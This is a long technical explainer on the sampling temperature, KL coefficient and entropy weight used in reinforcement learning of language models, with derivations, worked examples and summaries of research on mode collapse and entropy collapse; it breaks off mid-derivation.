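# Sampling temperature, KL coefficient and entropy weight in reinforcement learning of language models

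## What are the three settings, and why is each called a temperature?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it produces, whereas supervised learning gives it examples to copy. A language model answers a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the scorer is a second model that has learned people's preferences between answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the scorer is a program that checks a final answer or runs tests on code, it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT in 2022.

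Anyone training a language model with reinforcement learning has to choose three numbers that practitioners loosely call temperatures. The sampling temperature T controls how random the model's word choices are while it writes its training answers. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The entropy weight α sets the size of a bonus for keeping the choice of words spread out. All three affect how random the model's output is, which is probably why people mix them up. Of the three, only β and α are part of the quantity that training maximises.

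### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position it takes the prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far, and computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the next token is drawn at random according to them. In reinforcement learning, this rule for choosing tokens is called a policy, written π. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Yang and colleagues point out that nothing else in the process is random, because the next prefix is always the old one plus the chosen token.

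A training step begins by sampling one or more responses, known as rollouts, for each prompt in a batch. The temperature T applies at this stage. Large runs usually use a separate program for sampling. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, in which an inference engine generates the rollouts, a training engine computes the gradients, and the two assign different probabilities to the same tokens. A temperature set in the inference engine therefore applies in the training engine only if it is set there too.

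Each rollout then receives a reward, typically a single number for the whole response. Some algorithms subtract the KL penalty from this reward. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, the common algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) subtracts it token by token, while GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the usual choice for mathematics and code, adds the penalty to the loss instead.

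The software then turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response did than a baseline. Finally, the optimiser updates the model to make the tokens of responses with positive advantage more likely and those of responses with negative advantage less likely. This update includes the entropy bonus, weighted by α, and, in GRPO, the KL penalty. It may also use T a second time, if the training code divides its logits by T before computing the log-probabilities that it differentiates.

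### Softmax with temperature

Sampling at temperature T means dividing every logit by T before applying the softmax:

π_T(v | prefix) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The denominator sums over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the policy π itself, and at any other value it gives the tempered policy, π_T.

Suppose the policy gives the only two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The odds are 4 to 1, so the logits differ by ln 4, about 1.39. Setting T = 0.5 doubles that gap, which squares the odds to 16 to 1 and makes the probabilities 0.94 and 0.06. Setting T = 2 halves the gap, which reduces the odds to their square root, 2 to 1, and makes the probabilities 0.67 and 0.33. In general, tempering raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one.

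A modest change at each token compounds over a response. For ten such choices in a row, the probability of sampling the most likely token every time is 0.11 at T = 1, 0.55 at T = 0.5, and under 0.02 at T = 2. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, though at many positions one token is so likely that T hardly matters.

*A Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Framework for Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the two extremes of temperature for a kind of language model that fills in masked positions but uses the same softmax. At T = 0 sampling is greedy and always takes the token with the largest logit, while at infinite T every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The paper also notes that changing T alone cannot produce every possible distribution. Tempering never changes the order of the tokens, so no value of T makes the 0.2 token the most likely.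 Nor can any value raise the second-best token's probability relative to the first while leaving the hundredth's unchanged relative to the first.

When T differs from 1, π_T and π are different distributions. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that the rollouts come from π_T, so any average over them is an average under π_T, not π. The sampler is the distribution that generates the rollouts, and the learner is the distribution whose log-probabilities the training code differentiates. The temperatures are matched if the learner also divides its logits by T, and mismatched otherwise.

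### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the next token after a given prefix it is

H = −Σ_v π(v | prefix) log π(v | prefix)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The distribution (0.8, 0.2) has an entropy of 0.50 nats. A temperature of T = 0.5 lowers the entropy to 0.22 nats, and T = 2 raises it to 0.64, close to the two-token maximum of 0.69, which occurs when both tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.5 nats.

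Response entropy applies the same formula to whole responses. There are too many possible responses to sum over, but *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the chain rule: response entropy equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, provided that the responses are sampled from the policy itself. A policy averaging 0.3 nats per token over 1,000-token responses therefore has a response entropy of around 300 nats. Training logs and objectives mostly use the average per token. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the summed entropy by the response length before weighting it, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also uses a token-level average. At a length of 1,000 tokens, the same entropy weight would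 be a thousand times stronger if applied to the sum instead of the average.

Entropy does not measure quality. Low entropy means that a model's continuations are predictable to the model itself, as Mao and colleagues put it, but they can still be wrong.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two distributions. For the next token it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_v π(v | prefix) log [ π(v | prefix) / π_ref(v | prefix) ]

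The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference agree and positive otherwise. If the reference gives (0.8, 0.2) and training has moved the policy to (0.9, 0.1), the KL is 0.037 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.044, so the order matters, and the usual penalty takes the average under the policy. As with entropy, the KL between distributions over whole responses is the expected sum of the token-level terms. The reference π_ref stays frozen during training. It differs from the "old policy" in PPO and GRPO, which is the recent copy that generated the current batch and which the software refreshes regularly.

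### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training has to find out which change in the parameters raises the expected reward. For one prompt the expected reward is Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y), where r is the reward. The parameters appear only in π, so the gradient is Σ_y ∇π(y | x) r(x, y). This sum still runs over every possible response. The identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns it into an average:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

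This is the policy gradient. The software estimates it by sampling responses, multiplying each one's reward by the direction that makes it more likely, and averaging the results.

In the two-token example, token A has probability 0.8, token B has probability 0.2, and only B earns a reward, of 1. Drawing B raises B's logit by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and drawing A leaves it unchanged because A's reward is zero. The average increase is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which equals the slope of B's probability with respect to its logit.

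Estimates of this kind are noisy, and subtracting a baseline b from every reward reduces the noise. The gradient of the log-probability is then multiplied by r − b, called the advantage. The baseline doesn't change the average estimate, because the term it subtracts averages b Σ_y π ∇log π = b Σ_y ∇π, which is zero since the probabilities always sum to one. With b = 0.2 in the example, drawing B pushes its logit up by 0.64. Drawing A has an advantage of −0.2 and also pushes B's logit up, by 0.04. The average is still 0.16, but the variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The subtracted term is guaranteed to average zero only if the responses come from the same distribution whose logarithm the code differentiates, and mismatched temperatures break that condition.

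GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting this mean from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In an example from Mao and colleagues, four responses have rewards (1, 0, 1, 0). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are (1, −1, 1, −1). Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Jiang and colleagues build on a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

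Strictly speaking, the group mean is not quite a legitimate baseline, since it contains the very reward from which one subtracts it. The damage is small. The RLHF Book shows that subtracting the mean of the other responses, which is exactly unbiased, gives the same advantages multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the size of the group. With eight rollouts per prompt the plain group mean therefore shortens the expected gradient to seven eighths of its length and leaves its direction alone. (The division by the standard deviation is another matter, because it gives some prompts more weight than others.)

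Very little of this is visible in code. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* gives the simplest version in three lines, which take the mean reward of the batch as the baseline, subtract it from each reward, and set the loss to minus the average of advantage times summed log-probability. None of them records the temperature at which the responses were sampled.

### The objective, and what is missing from it

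Put together, the quantity that training maximises is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α · H(π)

with the average over prompts x and over responses y from the policy. Many runs use only part of it. The RLHF Book notes that many reasoning versions of RLHF code switch the KL penalty off entirely, which is β = 0, and plenty of runs set α = 0.

Both coefficients set how much reward one nat of KL divergence or entropy counts for. With β = 0.05, a policy that has moved 10 nats from its reference incurs a penalty of 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1. Doubling all the rewards halves the effect of β and α relative to reward. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes such a doubling, so in GRPO the coefficients weigh KL divergence and entropy against normalised advantages.) The sampling temperature divides logits, not rewards, so doubling every reward does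 not itself change the distribution at a given T.

T is not a term in the objective. Yang and colleagues also make this distinction, saying that temperature modulates exploration during decoding, while entropy regularisation operates on the training objective. Their formula for the policy includes the temperature, however, which causes confusion. If the training code also divides the logits by T, every π in the objective is effectively π_T, and the run trains the tempered policy. If it does not, the objective uses π while the rollouts come from π_T. In both cases, T affects training through the meaning of π and the sample of responses, without adding a cost or bonus to the objective.

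### Where the name comes from

The term "temperature" comes from statistical physics. Under the Boltzmann distribution, a system at temperature T is in a state with energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E / kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. A very cold system is almost always in its lowest-energy state, while a very hot one is about equally likely to be in any of its states. Replacing −E with a logit and dropping k gives the softmax with temperature, so the name is most literal for the sampling temperature.

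Reinforcement learning adopted the formula long before language models. In softmax exploration, also known as Boltzmann exploration, an agent estimates the reward Q that each action will bring and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q / T). At a low temperature it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, and at a high temperature it picks all actions with nearly equal probability. The formula is the same as for tokens, but here T divides estimates of reward, whereas a language model's logits initially come from training on text.

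The entropy weight is called a temperature because of a second use of temperature in physics, in the definition of free energy. A system at a fixed temperature settles into the distribution that minimises its free energy, which is average energy minus temperature times entropy. If reward replaces negative energy, this becomes maximising average reward plus temperature times entropy, which is an objective with an entropy bonus. Soft actor-critic, a 2018 algorithm best known for robot control, maximises this kind of objective, and its entropy weight is called the temperature. The name fits because the best policy under an entropy bonus alone is a Boltzmann distribution over rewards, with the entropy weight α as its temperature. The KL coefficient β is called a temperature for the same reason, since the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model reweighted by exp(r / β).

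In physics the two meanings give the same temperature, because the Boltzmann distribution at T is the one that minimises free energy at T. Whoever configures a training run chooses T for the sampler and β and α for the objective, and no law relates the three, so the temperatures can differ.

### Two traps in the notation

Physicists write β for the inverse temperature, 1/kT, so a large β means a cold system, concentrated on its lowest-energy states. The KL coefficient β instead acts as a temperature, because it divides the reward in exp(r / β). A large β therefore weakens the reward's effect and keeps the model near its starting point. Unlike a hot physical system, which approaches the uniform distribution, a policy under a very large β approaches the reference model, which may be sharply peaked.

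The letters also vary from paper to paper. Jiang and colleagues use β for the entropy weight in one equation and for the KL coefficient in the next, and their τ is a cut-off for picking out high-entropy tokens. Jin and colleagues use α for the entropy weight and β for the step by which an adaptive scheme raises or lowers that weight. Yang and colleagues use τ for the sampling temperature, while the RLHF Book uses τ for a trajectory and α for the learning rate. "β = 0.001" in two papers may therefore refer to different settings, so the reader has to check what β multiplies. In the table, T is the sampling temperature, β is the KL coefficient and α is the entropy weight.

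| Setting | Symbol | Place in the training step | Does it change the optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | T | Sampling of rollouts; also the update, if the training code divides its logits by T | It is not a term in the objective. With matched temperatures the objective applies to π_T instead of π |
| KL coefficient | β | Scoring (PPO) or the loss in the update (GRPO) | Yes: a larger β puts the optimum closer to the reference model |
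| Entropy weight | α | The loss in the update | Yes: a larger α makes the optimum more spread out |

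## What does the KL coefficient control?

When a KL penalty with coefficient β is the only regularizer, the optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward. This formula is enough to test the common belief that a larger β keeps a model's output diverse.

### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt, leave out the entropy bonus, and let π be any distribution over responses. Writing the KL divergence as an average puts the whole objective under one sum:

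J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing the denominator by its total, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns it into a proper distribution:

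π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so π* is the only maximiser. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must leave J unchanged to first order, so log(π/π_ref) must equal r/β plus a constant.

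The last equation also shows that a suboptimal policy π falls short of the best possible score by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that raising J is the same as reducing the divergence from π*. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore fits a model to a target distribution that β helps to define.

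No one can compute π* directly for a language model, because Z sums over every possible response. But the formula implies that the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations from that token, and then rescales. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, this average is 4.19 for a token from which the reference model reaches a correct answer half the time, and 1.64 for one from which it succeeds a tenth of the time.

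### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1. A is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while B and C are correct and earn 1. At β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for A and e² ≈ 7.39 for B and C. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.70, 1.48 and 0.74. Dividing these by their total, Z ≈ 2.92, gives the optimal policy, which is about (0.24, 0.51, 0.25).

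This policy has an expected reward of 0.76, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.5 × 0.45 gives a score of 0.54. Staying at the reference would score 0.30. Giving only correct answers, in a 2 to 1 ratio, would get the full reward of 1 but score 0.40 after the penalty. Always answering B would score 0.20.

| β | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
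|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.004 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.9999 | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| close to 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.64 |

B is twice as likely as C in every row. Both have the same reward, so both get the same factor, whatever β is.

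Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) also point out in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, at the optimum, r − β log(π*/π_ref) is the same for every response that the reference could produce. In the example, it is 0.54 for all three answers. A has a reward of 0, but it is less likely than under the reference, so subtracting the log term raises its value to 0.54. B and C are more likely than under the reference, so subtracting the term lowers their values to 0.54.

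### A temperature on reward

The optimal policy π* depends on the reward r and β only through r/β, so β acts as a temperature. Doubling both leaves π* unchanged. So does adding a constant c to every reward, because this multiplies both exp(r/β) and the normalizer Z by exp(c/β).

GRPO normalises the rewards but not the KL penalty, so a prompt's effective KL coefficient is β times the standard deviation of its rewards. If half of the rollouts are correct, the effective coefficient is β/2. If one in sixteen is correct, it is about β/4. The effective coefficient also changes as the model improves.

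The optimal policy approaches the reference model as β grows, because exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the responses with the highest reward, in the same proportions as under the reference model. When rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, this limit is the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out.

Setting β to exactly zero differs from taking the limit. Without a penalty, any mixture of B and C, or either one alone, earns the maximum reward of 1, so where the run ends up depends on the optimiser and on chance. A tiny positive β favours the reference odds, but only weakly. At β = 0.001, always answering B scores 0.0004 less than the 2-to-1 mixture.

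A real model may also be unable to represent the filtered reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small β then leads to collapse. Suppose the model in the example has only two options: answer correctly 99% of the time, with B and C in their 2-to-1 proportions, or always answer B. Always answering B gains 0.01 in reward and adds 0.47 nats of KL, so it scores higher on the KL-penalized objective at any β below about 0.021. The paper presents collapse as a qualitative prediction, and it is an open question how often such a choice arises in real training runs.

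### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a correct answer are 0.3 to 0.7. The evidence multiplies them by 7.39, which gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.76. The evidence is the same for B and C, so their relative odds stay at the prior value. A large β makes the evidence weak.

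The proof in the paper's appendix assumes rewards below zero and sets β to 1 so that exp(r) is a probability. These assumptions lose little generality, because shifting all the rewards does not change the optimum and β can be absorbed into the reward.

Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian reading because it separates choosing which distribution the model should have from working out how to get a model close to it. A run can fail at either. They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right frame for fine-tuning at all. They argue that maximising reward without the KL term makes a model degenerate, whereas methods that fit a target distribution without being reinforcement learning work well. They concede that their view gives limited guidance on choosing hyperparameters, presumably including β.

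*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that explicit KL penalties increase the proxy reward (the score from the learned reward model) reached at a given KL, but not the true reward that the proxy stands for. This suggests that stopping a run once it reaches a chosen KL works about as well as adding a penalty.

### Does a larger β mean more diversity?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference policy gives every option a nonzero probability, the optimal policy does too. The paper concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, but a nonzero probability can still be tiny. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy in the three-answer example gives A a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

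As β increases, the entropy in the table rises and then falls, with a peak of about 1.06 nats near β = 0.67. Raising β from 0.5 to 5 makes the policy less diverse, because the reference puts most of its probability on A. Entropy among the correct answers alone is 0.64 nats at every β. A larger β brings the policy closer to the reference, which increases diversity only if the reference is more diverse than the policy would otherwise be.

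GX-Chen and colleagues develop this into a general account. For any two responses, the optimum satisfies

log [ π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ] = log [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

With equal rewards the last term vanishes and β has no say. With unequal rewards it can be enormous. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equal responses more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Here the belief about β is right, since a larger value does soften the preference for the top-scoring response. (They note that an entropy bonus has the same sensitivity to small differences in reward.)

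When the higher-reward response is less likely under the reference policy, the KL coefficient β determines which response dominates. In one simulation, two good regions have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference strongly favours the lower-reward region. Setting the two log-probabilities equal predicts that the policy will switch to the higher-reward region as β falls below about 0.132. The policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

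*SAGE* (2026) describes the same multiplicative effect on rare answers and calls it low-density suppression. The name overstates the effect at the exact optimum. In the example, the reward raises C's probability from 0.10 to 0.25, but it cannot raise C's probability relative to B's.

GX-Chen and colleagues then tested the idea on language models. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. They trained with KL coefficients between 0.001 and 0.03 and several random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the base model already produced more often.

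The formula does not fully explain this result. At the optimum, the odds of 1 against 2 are the same as in the base model, so near-total collapse follows only if those odds were already extreme. The optimum does not explain the runs that settled on 2. More likely, the two answers earn the same reward and the KL penalty is too weak to hold their odds in place, so chance differences between batches accumulate. The experiment is good evidence that small coefficients do not protect diversity in practice, but weaker evidence that the shape of the optimum is the reason.

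Their remedy changes the reward instead of β. The anchor is the response most likely under the reference among the sampled responses that pass a quality threshold. Every other response that passes gets the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio between the anchor's reference probability and its own. In the three-answer example, C's reward would become 1 + 0.5 × ln 2 ≈ 1.35, and the optimum would become (0.19, 0.40, 0.40). On the 1-or-2 task, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often in many runs with this change.

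The gains elsewhere were smaller. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on chat prompts with the modified reward, gave 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. GRPO and the untrained model both gave 4.0, and the standard errors were about 0.25. The modified reward did not improve diversity measured by the similarity of text embeddings. On a molecule-design task, it produced somewhat more high-scoring molecules, but they did not cover clearly more structural families.

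*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the problem to the objective, arguing that maximising expected reward pushes the policy towards collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure, which is why β needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that the policy tends towards probabilities proportional to reward. The KL term then only has to keep the policy near the reference.

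### Steering towards a target KL

So far β has been a number that someone fixes before the run. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore fixed the KL and let β move:

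e_t = clip( (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 e_t)

β rises if the policy has moved too far and falls if it has stayed too close. The clipping limits each change to 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) documents the settings in OpenAI's original code: an initial β of 0.15 and a target of 6 nats. Its responses were 24 tokens long, so the target allows a quarter of a nat per token. (The guide describes the controlled quantity as the KL from the previous policy. In the formula of Ziegler and colleagues it is the KL from the fixed reference.)

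Under this scheme, the run determines β. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.45 nats leads to β = 0.5 and a target of 0.1 nats to β ≈ 1.1. Doubling all the rewards would double the β that the controller settles on and leave the policy unchanged. Some targets cannot be reached. The filtered reference is only 1.20 nats from the reference, so with a target of 2 nats the controller would keep lowering β towards zero and the penalty would disappear. A steadily falling β in the logs may be a sign of an unreachable target.

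*Pixelis* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller for a model that reasons about images. The controller targets a KL of 0.15 nats per token, within a corridor from 0.10 to 0.20, and adjusts β according to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It keeps β between 0.001 and 100, so β can vary by five orders of magnitude while the KL stays within a factor of two. A single value of β would therefore be a poor description of such a run.

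### What reasoning runs do with the penalty

In RLHF, the KL penalty also protects against a flawed reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, found that human ratings were highest at a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, which weakens this reason for a penalty, and many recipes for training reasoning models omit the penalty.

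NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites DAPO, VAPO, DeepCoder and Skywork's open reasoner, all from 2025, as arguing for removing the KL penalty because a model learning long chains of reasoning naturally moves away from where it started. NVIDIA responds that this argument mostly applies to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. NVIDIA started its own run from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason coherently, and kept the penalty, with β = 0.0001.

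In NVIDIA's report, which tests one 1.5-billion-parameter model, entropy fell sharply early in training and stayed low with plain GRPO and no KL penalty (β = 0). A KL coefficient of 0.0001 reduced the fall. An entropy bonus that switches on when entropy drops below a target also reduced it, as did DAPO's looser upper limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The report shows these results as curves, and NVIDIA's final recipe combines the KL penalty with the looser limit.

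A coefficient as small as β = 0.0001 still has an effect, even though the exact optimum at that value is practically the filtered reference. The penalty acts even where the reward gives no training signal, for instance on prompts where every rollout is correct. The way GRPO code estimates the KL may also matter. NVIDIA uses the common expression π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1, which averages to the right KL over samples from π but becomes very large when a sampled response is much rarer under the policy than under the reference. If the ratio π_ref/π is e¹⁰, the expression is about 22,000, and it exceeds 2 even after multiplication by 0.0001.

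Differentiating that expression directly on samples from the current policy gives, on average, the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which has the two distributions swapped. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may have ended up with this version by accident, and they derive its optimum, β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At β = 0.5, the three-answer example gives (0.29, 0.47, 0.24) instead of (0.24, 0.51, 0.25), with B still twice as likely as C.

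NVIDIA also found that the KL term could dominate the loss late in training and stall progress. To address this, it periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser state. When the first stage of training continued without a reset, scores on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, with the setup otherwise unchanged, validation scores kept improving. Because each reset changed both the reference and the optimiser state, the experiment does not show which change helped.

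If each round of training reaches its optimum, making the trained policy the new reference and training again has the same effect as lowering β. The first round ends at π* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. With π* as the reference, a second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again and ends at a distribution proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β), which is the optimum for the original reference at β/2. In general, n such rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/n. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the same relationship to estimate the optimal policy at a different β without training a new model.

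In the three-answer example, two rounds at β = 0.5 give probabilities of about (0.04, 0.64, 0.32). Each reset of the reference loosens the penalty, so the policy's expected reward can keep rising, but C remains half as likely as B.

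## What does the entropy weight control?

When an entropy bonus with weight α is the only regulariser, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r/α), and the reference model has no influence on it. Most training code for language models uses a version of the bonus that is easier to compute but has a different optimum.

### The optimum under an entropy bonus

For a single prompt, the objective with a bonus on response entropy and no KL penalty is

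J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − α log π(y) ]

The steps that gave the KL optimum work here too. Moving the reward inside the logarithm and normalising gives

J(π) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*)

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ_y exp(r(y)/α)

so π* is the only maximiser. A KL penalty with β = α would have the same optimum if the reference model gave every possible response the same probability.

In the three-answer example, α = 0.5 gives the wrong answer A a factor of 1 and each of the correct answers, B and C, a factor of 7.39. The optimal policy is about (0.06, 0.47, 0.47), compared with (0.24, 0.51, 0.25) under a KL penalty of the same strength. The entropy-weighted policy no longer reflects the reference model's 2-to-1 preference for B over C or its strong preference for A. It approaches one third for each answer as α grows, and an even split between B and C as α shrinks towards zero.

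Without a reference model, the optimum depends on the number of wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 wrong answers replace A and split its reference probability of 0.7. The KL optimum still gives correct answers a total probability of 0.76, because it depends only on the wrong answers' total reference probability. The entropy optimum gives each wrong answer a factor of 1, so correct answers get 14.8 out of 1,014.8, or about 1.5%. Lowering the entropy weight from 0.5 to about 0.11 would restore their share to 94%.

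With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L possible responses of length L, so the maximum entropy over those responses, L log V, grows in proportion to L. A weight on response entropy therefore has to shrink as responses get longer, which is a good reason to average entropy over tokens instead of summing it.

### Entropy in the return and entropy in the loss

Yang and colleagues note that an entropy bonus can be either part of a maximum-entropy objective or an auxiliary term in the loss. The two share a name and often a symbol, but they move the policy in different directions.

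Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds entropy to the return, the total reward that a response collects. A sampled response y gets r(y) − α log π(y) instead of r(y), and the policy gradient treats the whole amount as reward. This version has the optimum derived above.

To compute loss entropy, the software averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the positions in a rollout. It then multiplies this average by the entropy weight α and adds the result to the objective. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses this average, as implemented in the open-source training library verl, as its baseline for entropy regularisation. The token average is convenient because the software already has the full next-token distribution at every position, whereas log π(y) for a single long response gives a noisy estimate of entropy.

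A small example shows the difference. Every response has two tokens, and the first is either A or B. Three second tokens can follow A, but only one can follow B. All four responses earn zero reward, so entropy alone determines the policy.

With return entropy, the optimum makes all four responses equally likely. Three of them begin with A, so A has probability 3/4. By the chain rule, response entropy is h(p) + p ln 3, where p is the probability of A and h(p) is the entropy of the first choice. This sum is largest at the same value, p = 3/4.

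With loss entropy, A has probability 1/2. The code treats the sampled prefixes as fixed data when it differentiates, so changing p affects only h(p), which peaks when A and B are equally likely. The code also raises the entropy of the second choice after A, making its three continuations equally likely, but the gradient for the first choice does not include this later entropy. Each response beginning with A therefore has probability 1/6, and the response beginning with B has probability 1/2. Response entropy is then 1.24 nats, below the maximum of 1.39.

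The full gradient of response entropy has two parts:

∇E[ Σ_t H_t ] = E[ Σ_t ∇H_t ] + E[ Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | prefix) Σ_{s>t} H_s ]

Loss entropy keeps only the first part and omits the policy gradient term, in which the entropy of later tokens serves as the reward.

The gap remains when rewards differ. If the response beginning with B earns 1 and the others earn 0, then at α = 0.5 B has a probability of 0.71 under return entropy and 0.88 under loss entropy. Return entropy favours A more because A leads to three responses. Whether that is desirable depends on how those responses differ. If they are only different wordings of one idea, loss entropy arguably gives more sensible probabilities for the first choice.

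### Why entropy falls without a bonus

Without any control on entropy, a model usually becomes more certain quickly during reinforcement learning. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, with the KL coefficient at zero. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. Many papers call this rapid fall entropy collapse.

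Their explanation starts from how entropy responds to a small change in the logits. For one prefix, the slope of the entropy with respect to a token's logit is

∂H/∂z_v = −π(v) [ log π(v) + H ]

Multiplying each slope by the change in that logit and summing over the vocabulary gives the total change in entropy. Since −H is the average of log π(v), the sum is a covariance:

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(v), Δz_v ), with v drawn from π

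*CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the same derivation step by step. Entropy falls if the update raises the logits of tokens that are already likely, and rises if it raises the logits of unlikely tokens.

The next step is to put in the logit changes that the algorithm makes. Under the natural policy gradient, a version that corrects for the shape of the policy's parameter space, each logit changes by the learning rate η times the token's advantage A(v). Entropy then changes by

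ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(v), A(v) )

Under the ordinary policy gradient, the logit change is η π(v) A(v), so π(v) A(v) replaces A(v) in the covariance.

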